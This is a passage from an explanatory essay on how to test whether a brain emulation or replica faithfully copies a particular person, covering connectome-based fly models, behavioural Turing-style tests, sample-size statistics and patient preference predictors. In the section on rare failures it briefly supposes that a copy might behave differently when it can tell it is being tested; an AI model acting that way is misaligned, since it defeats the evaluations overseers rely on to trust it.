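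A wiring map would eliminate only some of this variety, by showing where a synapse's strength must be zero because the synapse doesn't exist. The models were also only "semi-realistic", as Prinz and colleagues put it. Later work has found the same pattern in other models of this circuit. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, the researchers selected model circuits whose neurons all started and stopped firing in the same order, with similar timing, and seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

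Given these results, an emulation of Coles with some synapses twice as strong as his might still do everything his brain did, because other parameters might compensate. A structural test that failed it for those synapses would be too strict. But an emulation tuned until its activity matched a recording could have the wrong parameters throughout, and comparing it with the recording wouldn't reveal the error.

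Wrong parameters start to matter when conditions change. Prinz and colleagues suggested that many of their circuits might be ruled out if they also had to work under the neuromodulators that act on the real one. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 circuits with different parameters but similar output, generated by adding a neuromodulatory current to the 2004 model. When researchers altered each circuit's parameters, its rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own conductances. This is a problem for anyone working from a wiring map, because electron microscopy shows synapses well but ion channels hardly at all. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* fitted 31 parameters for the equivalent circuit in a crab, and also started from the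 observation that neural systems can be robust to some changes and highly sensitive to others.

Two circuits could therefore keep the same rhythm under normal conditions but behave quite differently when a hormone arrives or the temperature drops. A person's brain goes through changes like these constantly, so an emulation of Coles might pass for him when calm and rested but respond to grief in a way he never would have.

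Richer behaviour may not remove the ambiguity, even though a person does far more than a lobster's stomach. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 artificial networks on four tasks and compared their solutions. More complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection weights less alike. Artificial networks are very different from brains, so the result only suggests that demanding tests could establish what a brain does without establishing how it is built.

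### When the wiring is known and the cells are not

In the lobster studies, researchers varied the synapses. A team with a connectome knows the wiring but has to guess the properties of the cells. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how well the wiring alone predicts neural activity.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used two artificial networks. The "teacher" stood for a real brain. The "student" had exactly the same connections as the teacher but lacked the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to input. They adjusted the student until it reproduced the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others. They did this with several teachers, including two with wiring from fruit flies. One used a larval circuit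 for movement, and the other used the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a preprint, found that the connectome alone was often not enough to predict neural activity, because networks with the same wiring but different cells could perform the same task with different internal activity. When one network (the student) had the wiring of another (the teacher), recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove this ambiguity, and the student then predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. Recordings from the subset did not help a student that lacked the teacher's wiring to predict the rest.

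How many neurons they had to record depended on the *dimensionality* of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns that make it up, and not on the total number of neurons. If a million neurons mostly rise and fall together in ten patterns, a few well-chosen recordings provide much of the information needed. Their theory also gives a way to choose which neurons to record first.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to emulate a living person, because it means that recording a small fraction of the brain might be enough. But the student and the teacher followed equations of the same form, so the student only had to find the right numbers. A real brain may contain processes that the student's equations leave out. Coles also left no recordings of single neurons, so an emulation of him would have only the part of the data that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found was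 often insufficient.

Researchers can also narrow down the candidates by disturbing the tissue and seeing which model predicts the result. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes artificial networks that were given some features of real cortex, such as spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, and fitted to neural activity. Some of these features improved the models' predictions of what would happen when neurons were switched on or off with light, both in simulated data and in living mice.

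### What the fly models predicted

The adult fruit fly is the most complex animal for which anyone has tried these ideas on a whole brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model whose wiring came from FlyWire, a connectome of a female fly. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) gives its size as 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. The model used "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually lose what they have added, and fire when the sum reaches a threshold. Each neuron excited or inhibited others according to the transmitter it was thought to use. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the modellers fitted only one number, which scaled the strength of all the synapses together.

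They then switched on chosen taste neurons in the model, such as those that detect sugar, water or bitter substances, and noted which other neurons responded. They did something similar for the circuit flies use to groom their antennae. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions matched the results of experiments on real flies. The model also led to the new finding that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding.

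This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but how impressive depends on the score from always predicting the most common result. If four in five of the neurons tested had no effect on feeding, for example, guessing "no effect" every time would score 80%. The tests also concentrated on two well-understood circuits, so they cover only a small part of what the whole-brain model does.

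Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, approached the missing cell properties differently. They built a network from the wiring among 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained its unknown parameters until it could detect motion, without fitting it to any recordings of neurons. Its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. In effect, they used knowledge of what the circuit was for in place of knowledge of how each cell responded. It is hard to see how to do this for an individual person. Flies of one species all need to detect motion, so the same training task works for all of them, but no known task would distinguish the settings of Coles's brain from those of other people's.

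In a third study, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), researchers built a network of 172,433 neurons from a connectome that includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of a spinal cord. They kept every parameter of Shiu's model at its published value and looked at where the network reproduced known biology and where it failed. A signal passed along a pathway when the pathway supplied at least about 2% of its target's input. The researchers traced the failures to an electrical synapse and the ongoing activity of a living nervous system, both of which a wiring diagram leaves out.

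Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, announced its fly with a simulated body in March 2026. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how it works. Every 15 milliseconds, software converts events in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, into currents in the matching sensory neurons of the brain model. Activity then spreads through the network, and a few output neurons control the body. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets forward speed, and MN9 extends the mouthparts. For vision, the company fed the output of Lappalainen's model into Shiu's, but Digitaltoo notes that the developers regard this part as unfinished.

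The body has 87 joints. A command to go faster doesn't specify how to move each of them, so something outside the brain model must turn a few signals into coordinated steps. The realistic walking is therefore weak evidence about the brain. The Decoder reported at the time that Eon had released the code for the brain, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not the connection to the body, which was the only new part. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* mentions 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, but attributes it to the 2024 research, so the figure doesn't measure the embodied fly. Shiu, who also co-authored the report that gives the 91% figure, holds equity in Eon, as that report discloses.

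Six months later, Mineault wrote of the game-playing flies that "we have not uploaded flies". The review *Connectomes* calls this type of simulation "a twin of the wiring", run in a single state with assumed dynamics, not a twin of the living brain. It also identifies two sources of error. Software predicts each neuron's transmitter and sometimes gets it wrong, which can turn excitation into inhibition. Modellers also estimate the strength of a connection by counting its synapses, although strength probably doesn't rise in proportion to the count. If they have the relation wrong, their estimates for all the strong connections will be wrong in the same direction, so the errors won't cancel out.

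None of these models was tested for whether it matched a particular fly. Imaging a brain by electron microscopy destroys it, and the experiments that confirmed the models' predictions used other flies. Their agreement shows that a model behaves like a fruit fly, but it is little evidence that the model behaves like the fly that supplied the wiring. The wiring maps may not be accurate enough to distinguish individuals. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) cites a paper titled *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome and break trained circuit models*. If that holds generally, a tester who found a mismatch between two maps couldn't tell whether they came from two animals or from two attempts at mapping one.

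Smaller animals have not made validation much easier. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have around ten wiring datasets for it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations with a body and surroundings now reproduce its basic behaviours, but that researchers have recorded only about half of its neurons at single-cell resolution, and about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish. Many of these recordings are too slow to detect individual spikes. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation and so had no obvious motive to understate progress, stated in *Carboncopies Connect* in December 2025 that there was "no validated working model of any brain".

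### Reading a memory from preserved tissue

In Coles's case, a structural test can use only what remains in the tissue, so much depends on whether his memories are there. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a scan to lose whatever the brain held only as ongoing activity, such as working memory, which they think would probably cause amnesia for the period just before scanning. They are more optimistic about the rest. People have recovered from comas, and from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped, and they were still themselves. Whatever stored their long-term memories must have survived without that activity.

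A scan might miss some of the structure that survives in a chilled living brain, because that structure might include molecular details that preservation damages or that a microscope can't show. To show directly that a scan can capture memory, researchers could use only a map of an animal's synapses to work out something the animal had learned. The Carboncopies Foundation and the Brain Preservation Foundation support a $100,000 prize for the first team to do this with a "non-trivial" memory. In November 2025 they gave four papers $25,000 each for progress towards it, but nobody had yet won the main prize. The organisers hoped somebody would within a few years.

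According to the Carboncopies Foundation, researchers at the award event were still debating how complex a memory must be to count as non-trivial, and whether the winning team must also extract from the wiring the mechanism the brain uses to read the memory. The second question matters for emulation because an outside observer might learn to recognise the trace of a memory in a connectome and still be unable to build a model that remembers.

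Even a win would be evidence about only one kind of memory in one kind of animal. It would remove one objection to emulating Coles by showing that the information can survive in a static map. But it would provide little evidence about whether the map also contains his temperament, which may depend more on the chemistry that electron microscopy misses.

### Practising on brains with known answers

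When a model of a real brain fails, it is hard to find out why, because nobody knows the correct values to compare it with. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested getting around this by making "phantom datasets" from artificial brains. They mentioned NETMORPH, a program that grows simulated neurons with realistic branches. A researcher can cut the simulated network into virtual slices, give the slices to a reconstruction team, and compare the team's network with the original.

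The Brain Emulation Challenge, which Carboncopies Foundation was preparing to launch at the end of 2025, extends the idea to function. The organisers generate synthetic brains and the data a laboratory might have collected from them. Entrants apply their methods to the data to build a working model, which the organisers compare with the original. They can then tell entrants whether their method went wrong and where. The foundation hopes the challenge will speed up brain emulation research as shared image collections sped up machine vision, by letting researchers compare methods on the same data.

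Synthetic brains allow tests that can't be run on Coles's brain. The organisers could restart the true network from the same state as often as they liked to measure its noise directly. They could look for errors that are small at every synapse but large in total. They could also test the reconstruction under conditions absent from the data, to see whether it imitates the original only in the circumstances its makers recorded. And they could generate a hundred brains of the same type and check whether each reconstruction resembles its own original more than it resembles the other ninety-nine, which is the roadmap's criterion for an individual emulation.

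A synthetic brain contains only the mechanisms its designers know about. If real neurons depend on some undiscovered modulator, neither the synthetic brain nor the entrants' models will include it, so a method could score perfectly in the challenge and still fail on a person. A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one, because a method that can't recover a simplified brain from ideal data has little chance with a real one. At a workshop on the challenge in February 2025, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued that inferring function from brain data is fundamentally hard, especially at large scale, and may require new kinds of molecular measurement. Researchers could use synthetic brains to estimate how much such measurements would help before anyone pays for them.

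### Duplicating a brain instead of simulating it

All these tests compare numbers in a model with measurements of a brain. Some philosophers think that a model could match every number and still lack something that matters. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* sets out what else a physical duplicate would need. In its account, a scientific model consists of mathematics and an interpretation. The interpretation specifies which measurable properties the variables stand for and which causal processes the equations describe. A system *simulates* the target if its states map onto the mathematics, and *duplicates* it if it also has those properties and runs on those causal processes.

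The paper illustrates this with a model of a forest fire, in which each square of a grid is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree. A laptop running the model simulates a fire by charging and discharging capacitors, and nothing burns. Students get closer if they lay candles on a chessboard, then light and remove them according to the model's rules. Their "trees" really burn, but the students spread the fire by hand. If they instead lay out matches so that each one ignites its neighbours, they have made a duplicate, because heat spreads the fire just as it does in a forest.

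For brains, the paper applies the definition to a 2008 model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, with a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses, and derives six necessary conditions:

1. The system contains vast numbers of objects with the measurable properties of neurons, such as electrical potential and capacitance, and of others with those of synapses.
2. The neuron-like objects produce spikes.
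3. Their dynamics depend on the transport of ions.
4. Dopamine and enzymes regulate the synapse-like objects.
5. The synapse-like objects change in both the short and the long term.
6. All these objects have appropriate connections to one another.

An emulation on an ordinary digital computer fails several of these outright because it has no ions or dopamine, only numbers that represent them. By the roadmap's definition it could still be an emulation, since F can equal f in any medium. Whether it qualifies can therefore depend on which definition one adopts.

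As a partial compromise, the paper accepts that the medium is irrelevant if what matters is the brain's computation, just as a magnetic logic gate can duplicate the logic of an electronic one. But it still requires each variable in the model to correspond to a measurable quantity. This is a problem for digital computers, which typically spread each number over 32 capacitors according to a code. The paper's candidates for passing this test are analogue chips built with memristors (components whose conductivity depends on the current that has flowed through them), and only for simple models of neural computation.

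Whether to require any of this depends on the sense in which the copy must count as the person. An emulation of Coles could answer his letters without any ions. If consciousness needs the brain's physical causes, as the philosopher John Searle held, only a duplicate could have a mind like Coles's. Those who agree with David Chalmers that the right organisation is enough will see no reason for the third and fourth conditions. Measurements of the emulation can't settle that dispute, because both sides could accept them all.

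The six conditions also don't pick out a particular person, since any normal human brain would satisfy them. The paper considers a stronger duplicate, which would share all the causal powers of one individual's brain and so have the same memories, emotions and perceptions. It rejects this as far more than anyone needs to explain an ability such as understanding Chinese. The stronger duplicate is much closer to what Coles's friends would want from a copy of him.

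## Behavioural tests and where to set the pass mark

Coles's friends would probably judge the emulation by writing to it and deciding whether its answers sounded like him, not by examining its synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom's personalised Turing test is based on this idea, but they leave the rules open. Whoever runs the test has to choose the judges, the questions they may ask, the length of the conversation and the pass mark.

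The personalised Turing test adapts the ordinary one, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the ordinary test, as McDermott (2013) describes it in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program for a time fixed in advance, such as an hour. The program passes if the judge can't identify the person more reliably than by flipping a coin. In the personalised version, the person is the original, and the judge already knows them.

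### Judges, questions and time

Strangers would make poor judges because they can tell only whether the copy sounds human. McDermott remarks that a program based on somebody's aunt need only sound as if it might be someone's aunt. He doubts that anyone will ever simulate a particular person well enough to fool their close friends. Fooling friends would be much stronger evidence that the copy is faithful, though each friend knows only part of the original person.

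Judges also differ in how hard they probe. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. People who set out to probe the program were rarely fooled for long, but a widow talking to a copy of her husband may not want to probe it.

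Testers can also make the opposite mistake and fail a good copy for a reason that has nothing to do with the original. McDermott points out that a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a program that answers both at the same speed is easy to detect. An emulation of Coles that ran at 1/120th of natural speed would be detected at its first reply, even if every word was right. The testers could hide the difference by delaying both sides' messages, but they would then learn nothing about how quickly the copy thinks compared with Coles.

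Whether the test measures manner or memory depends on which questions are allowed. Set topics, as in the game that Wellyanto and colleagues devised, mostly test manner. With open questions, a friend can test memory too, but only memories the friend shares with Coles, so no conversation could confirm that the copy remembers something he never told anyone.

When a critic objected that a machine with prerecorded answers would know nothing of recent events, Block replied that its makers could simulate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for 25 years. Likewise, a perfect emulation of Coles would know nothing that happened after December 2014. A question about last month's election would identify it as an emulation without revealing any fault in it. The testers could let it catch up on the news first, but they would not have Coles's reactions to compare with its own.

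A longer test is generally harder to pass. In ten minutes a judge can sample the copy's turns of phrase. Over several weeks the judge would also see whether it repeats itself, learns from what people tell it, and stays annoyed about the things that annoyed Coles. No length is obviously the right one, and Block observes that few human beings could pass a Turing test that lasted ninety years.

### How many correct guesses are too many

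On McDermott's criterion, a copy passes if judges do no better than chance, but testers need many guesses to establish that. Suppose ten friends each talk to the living Coles and to his copy, and seven identify him correctly. If all ten were guessing, at least seven would be right about 17% of the time, so the result is compatible with a perfect copy. It is also the expected result if each friend has a 70% chance of telling them apart.

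To detect a smaller advantage, in which friends are right 60% of the time, testers would need about 150 independent guesses. This assumes they accept a 5% risk of failing a perfect copy and want an 80% chance of noticing the difference. Few people have 150 friends who know them well. Asking the same ten friends to guess fifteen times each would not solve the problem, because a friend who has noticed a telltale habit will look for it again, so the guesses would not be independent.

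Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questioning. If testers used this lenient pass mark, a copy of a person would pass even if that person's friends could identify it as the copy in seven conversations out of ten.

A score well below 50% isn't a clear pass either. If eight friends in ten take the copy for the real Coles, they do worse than chance, so the copy passes on McDermott's criterion. But the friends can evidently tell the two apart, so the copy should fail on Sandberg and Bostrom's wording, which requires that nobody can detect a difference. The copy fits the friends' idea of Coles better than he does, perhaps because it uses his favourite phrases more often.

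### Linssen and Koene's battery

A conversation samples only a small part of what a person can do. Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of tests to help the builders of an emulation choose settings such as the length of each time step and the number of bits for each variable. It isn't clear in advance which values are good enough. The builders could compare the emulation's scores with the original person's, and use computing power where it improves the match.

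Some tests would examine the simulated network's activity, including firing rates, the intervals between spikes, patterns of spikes that recur across cells, groups of cells locked to a common rhythm, and the complexity of the network's response to a stimulus. Each measure contributes to an overall score, because no simple comparison works for systems with so many variables. Such tests can catch engineering faults. For instance, if the time step is too long, the simulated neurons may fire in unison when real ones would not, and this false synchrony gradually disappears as the step gets shorter. But Linssen and Koene concede that it can be hard to say what a test on spikes measures, because nobody yet knows, in general, what spikes mean.

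Psychologists already use most of the cognitive tests. In the N-back task, a person watches a series of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one N places earlier. In the Stroop test, they name the ink colour of a word such as "red" while ignoring the word itself. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how flexibly they change strategy when the feedback changes, and the Tower of London tests planning. Other tasks involve putting pegs in a board, playing an instrument, retelling a story or drawing a complicated figure from memory. Testers might record errors, reaction times and the person's own reports.

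The battery also includes tests tailored to the original person. Testers would ask about specific personal memories and set aptitude tests in the person's own field. For Coles, that might mean judging the documents behind a claim to be 115 years old. Linssen and Koene also include questionnaires about mystical experiences. Testers could induce such experiences in an emulation with simulated drugs.

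These scores make up a profile, and the emulation's profile has to match the original's, so scoring higher than the original counts as an error. Suppose the original scored 120 for verbal memory and 80 for planning, on scales where the average is 100. An emulation that scored 100 on both would have the same mean as the original but would be wrong by 20 points on each. One that scored 120 and 110 would be more capable than the original but a much worse copy than one that scored 118 and 82. The emulation also has to reproduce defects such as dyslexia.

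The rule works only if the original person took the tests first. If Coles never did, his testers have no profile to compare the emulation with. They could check only whether it performed like a normal, well-educated man of his age, and many other people's emulations would also pass that check.

### What a battery can establish

Linssen and Koene require each test to be reliable and valid. A reliable test gives consistent results across testers, days and versions. Testers can check this by comparing results from the test's two halves. They can also add questions that catch people who exaggerate, answer carelessly or try to look better or worse than they are. Reliability limits how strict the pass mark can be. If the original's score typically moves by eight points between sittings, an eight-point difference between original and copy is not evidence of a fault.

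A valid test measures what it is meant to measure, covers the whole ability, and predicts how people perform in real life. Two tests of the same ability should give closely related results. Linssen and Koene warn that published norms can mislead when the person being tested comes from a different culture from the people used to establish them. Emulations would presumably raise the same problem, since there are no norms for healthy emulations on measures such as how fast they press a button.

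One advantage of testing emulations is that their builders can run versions with different time steps or numbers of bits and see which scores change.

Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing fidelity. There is no agreed set of tests, nobody knows which existing tests overlap or what is missing, and it isn't clear what scores would be adequate. The choice also depends partly on which sources of information people trust. "Necessary" seems reasonable for fidelity but would be too strong for identity, since Coles would still be Coles even if a stroke ruined his scores overnight.

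Linssen and Koene expect a person's goals to change after uploading, and personality could change too. A different result on a personality questionnaire might therefore reflect a faulty scan or a normal reaction to no longer having a body. They suggest giving the first battery of tests straight after the upload, under defined conditions, before the person's view of themselves has had much time to change. This would reduce the effect of slow drift, but the first few hours might also be the most disorienting. Testers could learn more by comparing several emulations of the same person built with different settings. If all of them became more anxious to the same degree, no single setting would be the cause, but an error in their shared scan could be.

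### The table that knows every conversation

Block's 1981 paper contains the best-known argument that no behavioural test of this kind can be enough. He argues against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He describes a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence.

Block imagines programmers listing every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, which is a finite number because words and time are limited. They keep the strings in which one side's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can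 get through the hour this way without working anything out, and a longer test would only require a longer list. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence on display is that of the programmers.

Block suggests that the programmers give the machine a definite personality, such as that of his Aunt Bertha, so his argument bears on copies of particular people. He admits he hasn't shown that the machine could duplicate a real person's responses, but thinks his argument would be essentially the same if the programmers used a psychological or physiological theory of her to work out exactly what she would say. A table like that for Coles would pass any personalised Turing test of up to an hour. It could fill his role by post, provided each correspondence fitted within the hour, but if Block is right it would have no mind. In the roadmap's terms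 it would be a simulation, because Coles's brain didn't work by looking up lines in a list.

The obvious objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence. He also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the conversation to an 850-word version of English or adding tricks like Weizenbaum's, but accepts that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

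Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation such a machine could manage under the laws of physics. Speech carries about 5 bits of information per word, and at 200 words a minute this comes to β ≈ 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If a store of radius r holds α bits per unit of volume (with the constant for a sphere included in α), the longest test it can cover is about

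t = log₂(αr³) / β

Shieber makes the extremely generous assumption that a store can hold one bit in every Planck volume, a region far smaller than a proton. A store the size of the universe could then cover 36.6 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times wider, this would rise to only 37.2 seconds. Signals would take billions of years to cross a store that size, so when Shieber requires the answer to arrive in time, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. With a terabit in each cubic centimetre, a store one mile in radius could cover 5.6 seconds.

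Block could accept every figure, since his argument concerns logical possibility. But someone who has just spent an hour talking to a copy of Coles wants to know what kind of system it is, and Shieber's result does rule out a complete table. The copy must have been generating at least some of its answers, though the result doesn't show how. A system could combine a great deal of stored text with rules for adapting it, and be neither a table nor much like Coles.

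McDermott makes a different objection, that the table need not come from a team of writers. If scientists had a computational model of a mind, they might turn it into a table by applying mechanical rules for optimising programs. He thinks anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the resulting table with them too, so nobody can dismiss the table as unintelligent out of hand. He also notes that the argument needs a time limit fixed in advance and judges who can't compare notes. Two of Coles's friends would soon be suspicious if they found that the same questions had got them the same replies, with identical wording and pauses.

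Block's argument is still useful for designing tests. He describes a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but the games aren't evidence of his own ability. Similarly, when a replica finds the right passage in Coles's letters and repeats it, a good answer is mainly evidence that the archive is good. Testers should therefore rely on questions that the archive doesn't answer, provided they have an independent way of knowing what Coles would have said.

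Block also has some doubts about emulation. He imagines a computer that holds a description of all your neurons and calculates how their states change. He calls this machine "arguably" unintelligent too, but says he lacks the space to argue for this. In a footnote he allows that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, and says it counts against others that the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours. A faithful emulation might mirror those relations, but a transcript of its conversation wouldn't show whether it did.

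### Telling 75% from 80%

Many behavioural tests score a copy by how often its answers agree with the original's. The original's own *test-retest agreement*, which is how often they give the same answer when asked again later, sets a natural ceiling. Suppose a woman agrees with her earlier answers 80% of the time, and testers know this figure exactly. Her copy would agree with those answers 75% of the time in the long run. The number of questions they need to notice the difference is

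n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.80 − 0.75)]² ≈ 418

or about 420. The figure 1.645 limits the risk of failing a copy that really reaches 80% to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching one that reaches only 75%. With 420 questions, a copy fails if it matches her on 322 or fewer.

A shorter test is much weaker. With 50 questions and the same 5% limit on wrongly failing a good copy, testers would catch the 75% copy only about one time in six. If a copy passes whenever testers can't prove that it is worse than the original, sellers benefit from keeping the test short. The remedy is to require evidence instead that the copy scores above 75%. A copy whose true score is 80% would then need about 440 questions to have an 80% chance of passing, and a short test would fail nearly everyone.

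Both numbers are optimistic. If the testers must also estimate the woman's own consistency from a separate set of questions, they need about 860 in each set. The formula also assumes independent answers, but ten questions about ventilators may provide little more information than two.

An average can also hide where the disagreements are. The copy might match the woman 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and only 30% on the rest, which still gives 75% overall. If that last tenth concerned her children, she would be unlikely to accept that the copy was only five points short of perfect.

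### Failures that never turn up in the test

Testers may want a copy to make no serious mistakes at all. If a copy fails with probability p on each independent trial, it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with no failures at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the copy could still be failing 1% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

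An error rate of 1% might be fine for a copy that answers letters, but it would be alarming in one with the power to sell a house or refuse an operation, especially if many people had such copies. If 100,000 copies each made one such decision a year, 1,000 of those decisions would be wrong.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of situations in the test. If one question in a hundred concerns something grave, a set of 300 contains about three such questions. Even if the replica matches the original on all 300, its failure rate on grave questions could still be as high as 63% (since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Testers can partly fix this by including many more grave questions than would come up in daily life, but they need to know what the original would have chosen in each case.

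For the rarest decisions, testers may have nothing to compare the copy's choices with. Coles chose cryonics once, after earlier rejecting it, and testers cannot repeat that choice 300 times. They could ask a living original about hypothetical versions of it, but people do not always do what they said they would. The calculation also assumes that the copy behaves the same way in use as in the test, which may be false if it can tell when it is being tested.

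### Pass marks for different uses

How good a copy must be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let q be the chance that the copy gives the answer the original would have given, L the cost of a wrong answer, and c the cost of having a person check it. If a check always catches the mistake, relying on the copy unchecked makes sense only if

(1 − q)L < c, or q > 1 − c/L

If Coles's executor would spend twenty minutes apologising for a wrong reply to a routine enquiry, and five minutes checking the draft, skipping the check saves time on average when the copy is right more than 75% of the time. If a mistake is a thousand times worse than having to check, the copy must be right more than 99.9% of the time, and it would take roughly 3,000 trials without an error on decisions of that kind to show that. No realistic test would justify skipping the check on a decision to use up the last of the brain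 tissue, because checking is a small burden compared with the loss.

This reasoning suits the role sense of "counts as that person", where most of the harm from a mistake falls on others. It doesn't carry over easily to someone who hopes to survive as the copy. Koene argues that the right measurements depend on what an emulation is for, and that medical uses, up to replacing a whole brain, require both cognitive ability and a preserved sense of self. A test battery can measure cognitive ability, but testers would have little evidence of a preserved sense of self beyond the emulation's own reports, which a table like Block's would also produce.

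A strict pass mark may harm the emulations that fail it. Koene lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical problems. If builders make fifty versions of Coles and keep the one with the best profile, the forty-nine they discard may have been conscious. Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer emulations of different fidelity at different prices. They want a legal framework that recommends a minimum set of standard tests, partly because people who could afford only a cheap emulation might otherwise have to live with mental impairments.

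### As good as a relative

When a patient can't decide, doctors commonly ask a relative or another surrogate what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios and their surrogates predicted those choices. Across nearly 20,000 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

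Relatives' 68% accuracy is not enough to set a pass mark for a copy, even though society lets relatives speak for patients. It has to be compared with a *baseline*, the score that someone could reach with no knowledge of the individual, for example by always giving the most common answer. Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that the most common preferences among elderly patients predicted individual patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as their chosen surrogates did. So a system could match a relative without containing anything specific to the patient. Such a system might be useful on a ward, but it would be wrong to call it a copy of her.

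Rid and Wendler proposed using such statistics in a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. In 2018 the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared this to convicting a defendant on statistics alone. He argued that if such a conviction is wrong, we should also worry about treating a patient a certain way because most people like her would choose it.

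The personalised version, P4, is partly an answer to that worry. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) suggest giving the language model records of a patient's earlier treatment decisions as well as her writings, so that its prediction would rest on evidence about her. It could also spare relatives some of the burden of guessing. But most people write very little about ventilators or feeding tubes, and what they write while healthy may not match what they would choose when ill. With little relevant text, the model might give the population average in the patient's own style. Her family might find that answer more persuasive than a bare statistic, even though it would be no better evidence of her wishes.

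A fair trial would therefore compare the P4's predictions with those of the patient's relative and with the most common answer, using questions the patient had answered but that were not in the model's data. Only a clear lead over the most common answer would show that the model had captured something specific to her.

Even then, "at least as good as a relative" would be a sensible standard only for a model that advises. Relatives are not consulted only because they predict well. The patient may have chosen her daughter because she trusts her, whether or not the daughter guesses right, and the daughter can question the doctors, notice that her mother seems frightened, and answer for the decision afterwards. A model that scored 73% against the daughter's 68% would be worth consulting, but the five-point lead alone would not justify letting it overrule her.

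The trial would also be a better test of the method than of any one copy. Distinguishing 73% from a known 68% takes about 520 answers, and no sick person will sit through that many scenarios. Researchers would have to pool answers from many patients, and the model could do well on average while being badly wrong about some patients. One patient might manage 30 scenarios. If the model matched her on 21, its true rate of agreement with her could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%.

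## Replicas built from writings and recordings, and how well they match

People proposed replicas well before software could make a convincing one. In the early 2000s the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge developed *personality capture*, in which people answer questionnaires with thousands of items to leave a lasting record of their personality. Martine Rothblatt, the entrepreneur behind Sirius satellite radio, popularised the *mindfile*, a store of someone's messages, photographs, videos and other digital traces. She expected future software to turn it into a working mind.

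Both proposals left the hardest step to later technology. A questionnaire can record that someone dislikes opera, but not what they would have thought of a film they never saw. A language model will answer any question, whether or not the record supports the answer. The writer Alexey Turchin calls one use of this ability *sideloading*, which means giving a language model a very long prompt of facts, memories and samples of speech from a living person. He has made a sideload of himself.

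### How builders use the material

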